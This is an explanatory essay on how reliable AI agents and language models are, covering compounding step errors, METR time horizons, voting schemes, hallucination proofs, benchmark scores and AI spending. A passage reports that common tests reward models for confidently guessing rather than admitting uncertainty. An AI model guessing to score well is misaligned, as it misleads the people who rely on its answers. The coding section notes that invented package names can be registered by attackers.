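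Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the best-known members of the group, stand between deep learning's critics and its defenders. They agree with the defenders that capability is advancing quickly, but they argue that reliability lags behind and will continue to unless developers make it a goal of its own. They think this lag may help explain why agents have changed the economy only gradually despite their test scores. They also blame obstacles that no model can remove by itself, such as the time organisations need to change how they work.

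Narayanan and Kapoor's view doesn't imply that deep learning is a dead end. They leave open whether general methods, such as reinforcement learning and more computation when a system is used, will improve every aspect of reliability or whether each aspect will need its own painstaking work. Gary Marcus expects errors on unfamiliar cases to persist, however hard developers work on them, unless developers add something to the networks. To tell these views apart, developers would have to train agents specifically for consistency and for recognising their own mistakes, then test them on unfamiliar tasks. Large gains on those tasks would support Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that targeted work can help, while repeated failure would support Marcus's view.

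## How small errors add up over long tasks

An error rate that looks negligible on one step can make an agent useless for a long job. Suppose a complicated group refund takes 100 steps, and a mistake on any of them spoils the result. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, regardless of what happened on the others, the chance of completing $n$ steps correctly is

$$p^n.$$

An agent that gets 99% of steps right will finish 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 90% of the time. The longest task that the agent can complete with success rate $s$ is

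$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} \approx \frac{-\ln s}{e},$$

where $e = 1 - p$ is the error rate per step. Halving $e$ therefore roughly doubles the length of task the agent can complete.

| Errors per step | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

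Critics use this arithmetic to explain why agents fail at long tasks, but it can also support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny improvement on a test of single steps, yet it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. Further spending might therefore greatly extend the length of tasks models can complete, even when it seems to improve accuracy less and less.

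The error per step would have to fall quickly, though. If it fell only as fast as the prediction error in OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, 15 times the computation would lengthen the tasks agents can complete by only about 15%. The time horizons METR measures have grown far faster than that, so either agents make fewer mistakes than the scaling law would suggest or they have become better at correcting them.

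### LeCun's argument that LLMs must drift into error

Yann LeCun has used the same calculation since at least 2023 to argue that LLMs are "doomed". LLMs are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If $e$ is the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, "assuming independence of errors", according to a slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. In posts reproduced in *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun adds that training can make $e$ smaller but cannot eliminate the problem. He thinks a solution would need models that are as fluent as LLMs but not autoregressive.

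The formula applies to anything that makes mistakes at a fixed rate and never corrects them, including a person copying figures from one ledger to another. To use it against LLMs in particular, LeCun has to show that they can't recover from mistakes or that their $e$ will stay too high, and neither follows from the algebra. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and reaches the right answer 90% of the time, $e$ is only about one in 95,000.

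LeCun acknowledged to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that treating errors as independent was a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. Fridman asked whether training might lead a model back towards the truth after an error. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but treats independence and the lack of recovery as assumptions to test, especially in systems where another program checks the model's output.

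Recovery can make a large difference. If an agent notices and fully repairs a share $c$ of its mistakes before they do any harm, its effective error rate falls to

$$e(1-c).$$

An agent that errs on 1% of steps but catches 90% of those errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%. This raises its chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 90%. Over 1,000 steps, its chance falls back to 37%, and it would have to catch 99% of its errors to reach 90%. LeCun is therefore right that imperfect checking only postpones the decline, but the decline hardly matters if it starts well beyond the length of any job people want done.

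An agent catches more of its errors in some kinds of work than in others. A booking system will reject a flight number that doesn't exist, but it will process a refund for a customer who isn't entitled to one.

### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord of Oxford University applied similar reasoning to METR's results, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant "hazard rate", which means that its chance of failing in the next minute doesn't depend on how far it has already got. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, so each agent would have a half-life. If $h$ is its 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task that takes people time $t$ is

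$$2^{-t/h}.$$

If its failure rate were constant over time, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the length of task it would complete 80% of the time, would be $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5 \approx 0.32$ times its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon would be about one seventieth of its 50% horizon.

This worked fairly well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes from the model's 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of smaller ones and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

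People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Perhaps people are better at fixing their mistakes. Ord also noted that METR's data combine people of different ability, so the most able may be keeping the average up on the longest tasks.

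The formula did much worse on Claude Opus 4.5. The model's 50% horizon was 289 minutes, so a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27. Ord withdrew his hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's results and found that every model's success rate fell more gradually with task length than a constant hazard would allow. A more gradual curve means higher success rates than a constant hazard predicts on very long tasks, but lower ones on short tasks, where an agent needs to be almost perfect.

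### What 99% reliability would mean for Claude Opus 4.5

For a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is $289 \times \ln 0.99 / \ln 0.5$, or about 4.2 minutes. METR's own type of curve, which is logistic in the logarithm of task length, gives a very different result. A curve with 50% at 289 minutes and 80% at 27 minutes must have

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)} \approx 0.585.$$

Its 99% horizon is $289 \times 99^{-1/0.585}$ minutes, which is about 0.11 minutes, or 7 seconds.

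Other curves fit the same two points. One is the Weibull curve from the analysis that changed Ord's mind, $2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$, which fits when $\kappa$ is about 0.48 ($\kappa = 1$ would mean a constant hazard). Another, invented here for illustration, assumes that each of METR's tasks has a constant hazard, with a half-life of 37 minutes for half of the tasks and about 800 hours for the rest.

| Assumption | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
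|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 93 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| Two kinds of task | 27 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Logistic in log time | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Weibull | 27 minutes | 2.5 seconds |

The constant-hazard curve misses the 80% figure. The other three curves match both figures exactly but still differ by up to a factor of 26 at 99%. Ord reports a twentyfold gap between the logistic and Weibull curves when each is fitted to the data separately. The logistic fits slightly better, but he finds the Weibull slightly more plausible in advance, and he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

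Even the 80% figure comes from METR's fitted logistic curve, not an independent measurement, according to a reply to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a February 2026 post by Jonas Moss. The reply appears to be from a METR researcher. The 7-second figure therefore comes from extending the same curve to 99%. In the updated version of the post, Moss allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty and concludes that METR's 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten.

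The 50% horizon is also uncertain, but this matters less. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) leaves open whether Opus 4.5's true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. With a constant hazard, that difference would only shift the 99% horizon from about 3 to 6 minutes.

These figures don't mean that Opus 4.5 makes a mistake every few seconds. In the two-kinds example, the agent has a 99% horizon of more than 11 hours on one kind of task and half a minute on the other. Someone could safely give it the first kind, but an average over both hides this. Real tasks may differ this much, since METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for its mostly software-related tasks. When Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* came out, the best systems completed just over 40% of a set of simple computer tasks that took people about two minutes. Failures on such short tasks probably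 come more from things the agent can't do at all than from small errors adding up.

The choice of curve affects forecast dates less than it affects the horizons themselves, provided that progress continues. To succeed 99% of the time on an eight-hour task, Opus 4.5's successors would need about 7 doublings of the horizon under a constant hazard, 12 under the logistic curve and 13.5 under the Weibull. At one doubling every four months, those would take a little over two years, four years and four and a half years. The forecast of nearly error-free days of software work by about 2028 assumed a steeper curve than Opus 4.5's, which would put the date around 2030. That date would move again if the curve changed shape or the doublings slowed.

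### Whether agents get safer as a task goes on

Ord interpreted the gradual curve as a sign that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. That would weaken the case against LLMs, because drifting into error would make failure more likely over time. But Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of success against task length can't show that the risk falls during a task. A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same gradual curve even if the risk of failure stays constant throughout each task, because the hard ones account for most of the early failures. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

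Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether an agent's hazard, its risk of failing at each moment, changes as it works. If the hazard is constant, the agent should succeed on both of two attempts at a one-hour task as often as it succeeds on one attempt at a two-hour task, because both require two hours without failure. This holds even if some tasks are harder than others. If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour of the long task is safer than the first, so the agent should complete the two-hour task more often than it succeeds on both one-hour attempts. If the hazard rises, it should complete the two-hour task less often.

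Zhao applied this test to two public sets of METR's results, with 170 and 228 tasks. The main analyses found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older set, results for all five of the strongest models suggested a hazard that rises at least part of the time. Results from the newer set were less clear. Three of five strong models showed the same pattern when Zhao compared attempts from separate batches, but none of ten did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

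Another 2026 preprint, which Zhao cites, found that an agent's 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of about 2.4 if it has to succeed four times in a row. With a constant hazard, it would shrink by a factor of four. The smaller drop means that an agent that can do a task once is fairly likely to do it again, which is useful to anyone deploying agents.

A rising hazard would fit LeCun's view that mistakes lead to more mistakes. But Zhao notes that the results could also arise if a task's difficulty for AI grows faster than the time it takes people. The test also relies on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm, such as that hard tasks are equally common at every length. To settle this, researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths.

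### Adding numbers for thousands of steps

Sinha and colleagues ran a simple version of that experiment. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't have to plan, and it had all the information it needed, so any failure had to be in carrying out the instructions.

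Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, was still fully correct less than half the time. If its error rate had stayed at 1% per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, even though the smaller ones could do a single step almost perfectly.

The researchers then tested why accuracy fell. They replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was. Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones after a long, correct history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. One mistake made the next more likely, which contradicts the assumption of independent errors in a way that favours LeCun.

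The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they didn't refer back to those answers. Asking a model to recheck its past work was less effective, because the checking used up space and introduced new arithmetic mistakes. Telling a model to check its work therefore doesn't guarantee a high $c$.

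A final test measured the longest list of numbers each model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, could add no more than six. GPT-5 managed 2,176 with reasoning, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every error made the final sum wrong, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error per 10,000 steps.

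These results refute the claim that LLMs must break down after a few dozen steps, but the task is a sum that a spreadsheet could do without errors. The researchers accept that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They read failed runs on more realistic tests and judged that earlier mistakes leading to new ones contributed to roughly 20% of failures on GAIA and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. They warn that it is hard to tell which steps in such runs were correct.

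### A million moves without a mistake

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

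In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk version with GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. They made a separate call to the model for every move, giving it the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asking for the next move and the new position. This kept a long history of mistakes from building up.

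For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often came from a model that had become confused. If the model is right with probability $p$ and its wrong answers are all the same, an answer that needs a lead of $k$ votes is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

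If each move is correct with probability $p = 0.999$ and there is no voting, the chance of a million correct moves is effectively zero. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the error rate per move falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of finishing without an error is about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so very long tasks need few extra votes per move.

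Voting works only if the model doesn't repeat the same mistake. In two runs on 10,000 sampled moves, GPT-4.1 mini never failed on the same move twice. But in the full run, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The experiment is a clear counterexample to the claim that a system built from LLMs can't avoid errors over a very long task. It doesn't show that the model could have done the work alone, because the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, each with one correct answer that the system could compare exactly. They call carrying out such steps *execution*, and leave *insight*, meaning ideas and plans, mostly to future work. Preliminary tests in which the system divided up the problem itself gave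 promising results, but those tests involved multiplying large numbers, where the answers are also easy to compare.

### Work that doesn't split into checkable steps

Someone planning a new airline route can't list all the steps in advance, because what they learn about demand may change the rest of the plan. Two good plans will also differ in their wording and probably in their recommendations, so a system can't generate several plans and pick the one that appears most often. It could use another model to choose the better plan, but that model can also make mistakes. If the plan rests on a bad assumption about demand, the airline may not find out until the route is running with half-empty planes.

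In another way, open-ended work is more forgiving than the calculation suggests. Under the formula $p^n$, a single mistake makes the whole task a failure, but a plan with a clumsy paragraph or a slightly wrong fuel estimate can still be useful. A long project may depend more on a few important decisions than on thousands of small ones. If so, better arithmetic and more voting would help less than better judgment, which METR's recent tests showed to be a weakness.

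Much ordinary work, such as handling a refund, falls between the route plan and the puzzle. Software can check some parts of a refund, such as the fare and the booking number, but others need interpretation, such as whether a customer's reason counts as an emergency. Voting could make the checkable parts extremely reliable. But if the model interprets the policy correctly only 40% of the time and usually makes the same mistake, requiring an answer to lead by three votes would lower its success rate to about 23%.

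## Whether the remaining errors are built into the method

Voting can't correct a mistake that a model makes every time, and more spending can't either if the method itself causes such mistakes. Two groups of researchers have published proofs about *hallucinations*, the false statements that LLMs present as fact. The proofs are sound, but neither establishes how often a working system will be wrong.

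### A proof that every model errs somewhere

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat an LLM as a computable function, a procedure that takes any string of text and returns another after a finite number of steps. Every real LLM fits this description, whatever its design or training. The three authors also assume a "ground truth" that gives every possible string exactly one correct answer. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one string incorrectly.

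Their proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor developed in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models, counting each stage of training separately, as $h_0, h_1, h_2$ and so on. List all possible questions as $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on. Then choose the ground truth $f$ so that

$$f(s_i) \neq h_i(s_i).$$

If the first model answers "7" to the first question, the correct answer is "8". If the second model answers "yes" to the second question, the correct answer is "no". Continuing this way makes every model on the list wrong at least once. To make every model wrong infinitely often, we can choose a correct answer to $s_i$ that differs from the answers of all the models up to $h_i$. Model $h_5$ then fails on $s_5$ and every later question.

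The researchers choose this truth to contradict the models, and they don't show that airline refunds or any other ordinary job resembles it. But they name some real problems that current LLMs must fail at large enough sizes, such as listing every string of $n$ letters from a two-letter alphabet. The list doubles in length with each extra letter, so any system that has to answer in reasonable time will also fail.

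The theorem applies to any computable function, including a program made entirely of hand-written rules, so it gives no reason to prefer such a program to a neural network. Xu and colleagues do leave room for hybrids, because a database or a symbolic tool can supply information about the truth that the training examples lack.

The theorem also doesn't involve probabilities. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny chance of coming up. A system that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but no airline customer would ever ask one. They prove that good enough data and a suitable algorithm can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as anyone likes, even though infinitely many errors remain. This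 shows that low error rates are possible in principle, but the proof doesn't assume that language has regularities a model could exploit, so reaching those rates could take far more data than anyone could collect.

### Facts that appear once in the training text

The second proof is closer to practice. It comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI. The proof covers base models, which are LLMs trained only to predict text. It turns a base model into a true-or-false classifier by counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The main result, leaving out small corrections, is that the model's rate of false output is at least twice its error rate as a classifier, measured on an equal mix of true and false statements.

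If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, the model can do no better than give each of the 365 dates the same probability. The classifier therefore labels them all false. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half the test, so its error rate is 50%. Twice that is 100%, close to the model's actual error rate, since it will state the wrong birthday 364 times out of 365.

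To estimate how many facts are missing, the researchers use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. It will rarely get Einstein's wrong, because many documents mention it. Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but it didn't cover questions put to the model or answers such as "I don't know".

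This resembles Marcus's claim that networks fail on cases their training examples don't cover, but it concerns facts that follow no rule, such as a stranger's birthday, which a symbolic program couldn't work out either. The same theory predicts few errors in spelling and grammar, which do follow patterns.

The 20% is not a forecast for any product. The full formula subtracts allowances for chance. For a perfectly calibrated model, one whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text, these allowances cut the guaranteed minimum to about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with 100 million. The 2023 version has a similar weakness. *Innovation* (2026) notes that it guarantees no minimum once the training text is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements, unless one adds an assumption about probabilities. The minimum also depends on which facts people ask about.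 An airline's customers mostly ask about fares and bookings, which the assistant can look up.

### Why models guess

Base models have to guess because they imitate text in which people usually either state a fact, such as a birthday, or don't mention it. A finished product can say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial program that never hallucinates because it answers only from a fixed list and a calculator, and declines every other question. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Xu and colleagues agree that a model that never answers never hallucinates, though any model that answers some unfamiliar questions will be wrong under some possible set of correct answers.

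Kalai and colleagues blame the way researchers grade models for the guessing that remains after further training. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave nothing for "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and charging

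$$\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points for a mistake. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, so guessing with 30% confidence loses 1.8 points on average.

The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment in which Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 4,326 factual questions. As a simple safeguard, each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced all four models' errors but also their correct answers, so an ordinary leaderboard would have ranked them lower for using it. When the instructions stated the penalty for a mistake, the safeguard raised their scores.

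Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when a mistake lost them three or nine points, so they would have done better by declining every question. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. This supports the researchers' view that common tests reward guessing. But they didn't train a model under the new scoring, so the experiment can't show how much of the problem better tests would fix.

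### Measured hallucination rates

Published hallucination rates differ widely, partly because researchers use different denominators. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests specialist knowledge in fields such as law, health and software. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of admitting it doesn't know, out of all the questions it doesn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate among the leading models, at 4%. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the lowest was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, though the questions have since changed.

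Models with similar net scores (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) can differ greatly in how often they answer wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answers about 22 of every 100 questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, or about 59 right and 5 wrong out of every 100. Fable 5.1 would be more useful to a researcher who checks every answer. Carbon would be better for an airline with no clerk to check the answers, provided that someone else could deal with the questions it declined.

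A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate, 1%. Even a model that knows very little can achieve that by declining to answer nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to.

Models can hallucinate often in long conversations. *HalluHard* (2026) tested them in 950 conversations on law, medicine, research and coding, where an early mistake can affect later answers. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. The cases were chosen to be hard, so these aren't rates for everyday use, but they show that web search only partly fixes the problem. More recently, The Next Web (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate in OpenAI's own testing was 4.2%, down from 12.2%.

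Progress is harder to see in coding. Models sometimes tell programmers to install software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register the invented name and fill the package with malicious code. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated a 2024 study of this problem, with about 40,000 outputs from each of five models. The models invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned, while the best model in the 2024 study invented 3.59%. Two years of general progress therefore didn't fix the problem in models that people commonly use. The new study can't show that the best systems have stopped improving, because it left out the most powerful models and included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. This failure should be easy to prevent, because a program can check a package name against a public register before showing it to anyone.

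### Puzzles that get harder

Missing facts are a smaller problem for deep learning than an inability to reason about unfamiliar problems, since a database can supply facts but not reasoning. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) surveys research on such reasoning failures. It distinguishes failures that come from the design of LLMs, limitations in particular fields, and inconsistent answers when a question is changed slightly. It deliberately leaves open whether LLMs reason as people do. The survey is a useful catalogue of what can go wrong, but it lists failures without the total number of attempts, so readers can't tell from it how often a current model fails or whether the failures are becoming rarer.

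In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple tried to measure where reasoning breaks down. They used four kinds of puzzle, including the Towers of Hanoi and a river-crossing problem, because they could make each one harder without changing its rules. They compared models that write out their reasoning, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that don't, such as DeepSeek's V3. On the easiest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and wrote less. On puzzles of medium difficulty, reasoning helped. On the hardest ones, both kinds of model scored zero. Critics of LLMs took the collapse as evidence that the models had only imitated reasoning.

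*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that the experiment mistook limits on output length for failures of reasoning. A 15-disk Hanoi puzzle takes 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to write out. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, but Apple's scoring marked the models wrong for not solving them. The reply also argued that a puzzle with a long solution isn't necessarily hard.

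The objection about unsolvable puzzles invalidates the results on those puzzles. The objection about length is only partly right, because models also failed at Hanoi with about eight disks, and that 255-move solution fits easily within their output limits. In July 2025, a group in Spain reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models still had trouble at around eight disks, but they solved very large river crossings once the researchers used only solvable ones. Later that year, the million-move Hanoi solution by Meyerson and colleagues showed that a small model could carry out the steps if other software kept track of the position. Apple had found a weakness in how models carry out long procedures alone, but it had not shown that systems built from those models share it.

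### Games without instructions

The Towers of Hanoi appears in many textbooks, so it is a poor test of how models handle unfamiliar problems. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a better one, the third in a series of tests that François Chollet began in 2019. In each game, the player sees a small grid of coloured squares and can take a few actions. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player must discover both by trying things. People can solve all of the games.

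The score depends on efficiency as well as success. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula. If a person playing for the first time needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the AI agent needs $a$, the agent earns

$$\min\left(1.15, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

for that level, and later levels count for more. The total can't exceed 100%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person earns only a quarter of the credit. If it does this on the first three levels of a five-level game and then gets stuck, it scores 10% for the game. A very low score can therefore hide some partial success, but a score near 100% requires an agent to finish almost everything about as efficiently as a person does.

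The best model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's context management, which controls what the model keeps in view as a game goes on. OpenAI's announcement featured the higher number, and the technology company noze's *GPT-6 Astra* contrasts it with the testers' figure of about 63%.

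These are results for two different systems built on the same model. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), which uses ARC-AGI-3 in its experiments, treats even a changed description of a game as a new test and keeps such details fixed when comparing agents. By that standard, 62.7% is the figure to compare with 0.50% and with the scores of other companies' models. The 99.9% measures what Astra can do with memory software that its maker designed for it, and may matter more to someone buying the whole product. It also suggests that much of the shortfall on the standard harness came from losing track of earlier discoveries, not from an inability to make them.

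Either figure counts strongly against the prediction that deep-learning systems would fail whenever they had to work out new rules. The test makers chose the games in advance and kept the scored ones private, so Astra can't have memorised them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as calling the model a "meaningful step change", including in how efficiently it learns. But 25 of the games are public, and developers had six months to practise on them and build others like them. An agent that has learned how such games tend to work has an advantage it wouldn't have in an unfamiliar office.

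### Failures that critics named in advance

Later models have repeatedly done tasks that critics published as examples of what AI can't do. In early 2020 Marcus published questions about everyday situations that OpenAI's GPT-2 couldn't answer. GPT-3 came out that year and answered most of them correctly. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis then published questions that GPT-3 got wrong, and Scott Alexander found in 2022 that a newer version could answer many of those.

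Alexander also bet a reader, in June 2022, that within three years an image generator would correctly draw at least three of five scenes. One was a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Image generators at the time could draw a woman, a raven and a key, but they often arranged them wrongly, which critics saw as a sign that the models didn't understand how the parts of a sentence fit together. Alexander claimed victory in September 2022 with pictures from Google's Imagen, but professional raters disagreed, and he agreed to wait. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o drew the scenes well enough for the judge to award him the bet.

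Counting letters is a third example, and the cause is better understood. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered two or three. LLMs process words in chunks, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek's R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one.

The critics reply that each fix is followed by new failures of the same kind. Marcus could point to Grok 3, which couldn't label the parts of a bicycle in 2025. Matching names to the parts of a picture is much the same problem as putting the key in the raven's mouth. Developers also read the critics' articles and can train models on the published examples, so passing those examples may show only that a model was trained on them.

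This reply is reasonable, but critics can make it however much the systems improve. Someone who searches long enough will find a failure in any imperfect system, and "the same kind" is vague enough to cover almost anything. The record refutes specific claims that scaling and further training would never fix a given task. It provides little evidence against the general claim, because nobody recorded how hard the critics had to look for failures.

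### Telling a repaired weakness from a displaced one

Suppose a critic publishes ten failures of a 2022 model and ten of a 2026 model. If it took 50 attempts to find the first ten and 5,000 to find the second, the failure rate fell from 20% to 0.2%. If it took 50 attempts both times, the rate is still 20%, and developers have only replaced the published failures with others. The two lists would look equally bad in either case, so critics could settle much of this argument by also reporting their failed attempts to fool each model.

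A better test would use a rule, such as "draw four objects in a stated arrangement", to generate new problems after each model's training ends. If the weakness has been repaired, models should fail less often on these problems and on related unpublished ones, such as labelling a diagram. If it has been displaced, they will improve on the old examples and little else. The letter-counting weakness looks repaired by this standard, because spelling a word out works for any word. The tendency to invent packages looks unrepaired, at least in the models tested, because the rate of invented packages on a large set of prompts hardly changed.

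For unfamiliar problems in general, the evidence from the ARC tests points both ways. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores on the first version stayed below 20% for about five years, until 2024, and the designers built each later version around limitations revealed by progress on the previous one. When the third version came out, models that had done well on the earlier puzzles scored almost nothing, which looks like displacement. Scores then reached 62.7% in only six months, much less time than the first version had taken. That could mean that systems were getting better at learning new things, or that developers were getting better at preparing them for tests.

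A model's score on the day a new test is released would help separate those explanations, since developers wouldn't yet have had time to prepare for it. But designers usually keep the problems that current models fail, so a low first score is partly a result of that selection. To avoid this, designers would have to choose tasks that people find easy without first trying them on any model.

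## What the spending has bought in performance and in revenue

The weight of deep learning's remaining errors as evidence against it depends partly on how much has been spent trying to remove them. The usual figures overstate this spending because most of the money has paid for data centres, many of which are too new to have affected the models people use today.

### Data centres and research

The largest figures are for capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on buildings and equipment that last for years. According to the *Financial Times*, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on it in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their plans in October at $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January, and their third-quarter spending at over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. *AI capex boom* (Business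 Standard, 2026) gives $207 billion for that quarter and close to $750 billion for the year, so the totals are well established. They include some spending largely unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

Fitzgerald estimates that the four companies have spent over $2 trillion on capex in their lifetimes, almost half of it since January 2025. A data centre takes many months to build, and training and releasing a model there takes months more. Some of the spending that critics cite against today's models therefore bought equipment that was not used to train them.

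Companies use data centres both to train new models and to answer customers' questions, and capex figures don't separate the two. Anthropic's accounts are slightly more detailed. According to *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (The Korea Times, 2026), a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus, $7.33 billion of the company's $12.65 billion in operating expenses for 2025 went on computing and infrastructure. But the $7.33 billion includes the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Adding it to the capex total would also count some chips twice, because Anthropic rents computing from Amazon and Google.

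The cost of training a leading model has risen enormously. AlexNet, the image network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, trained on two graphics chips in less than a week, according to *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020). An image system from 2019 needed about 1,000 specialised chips for six days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

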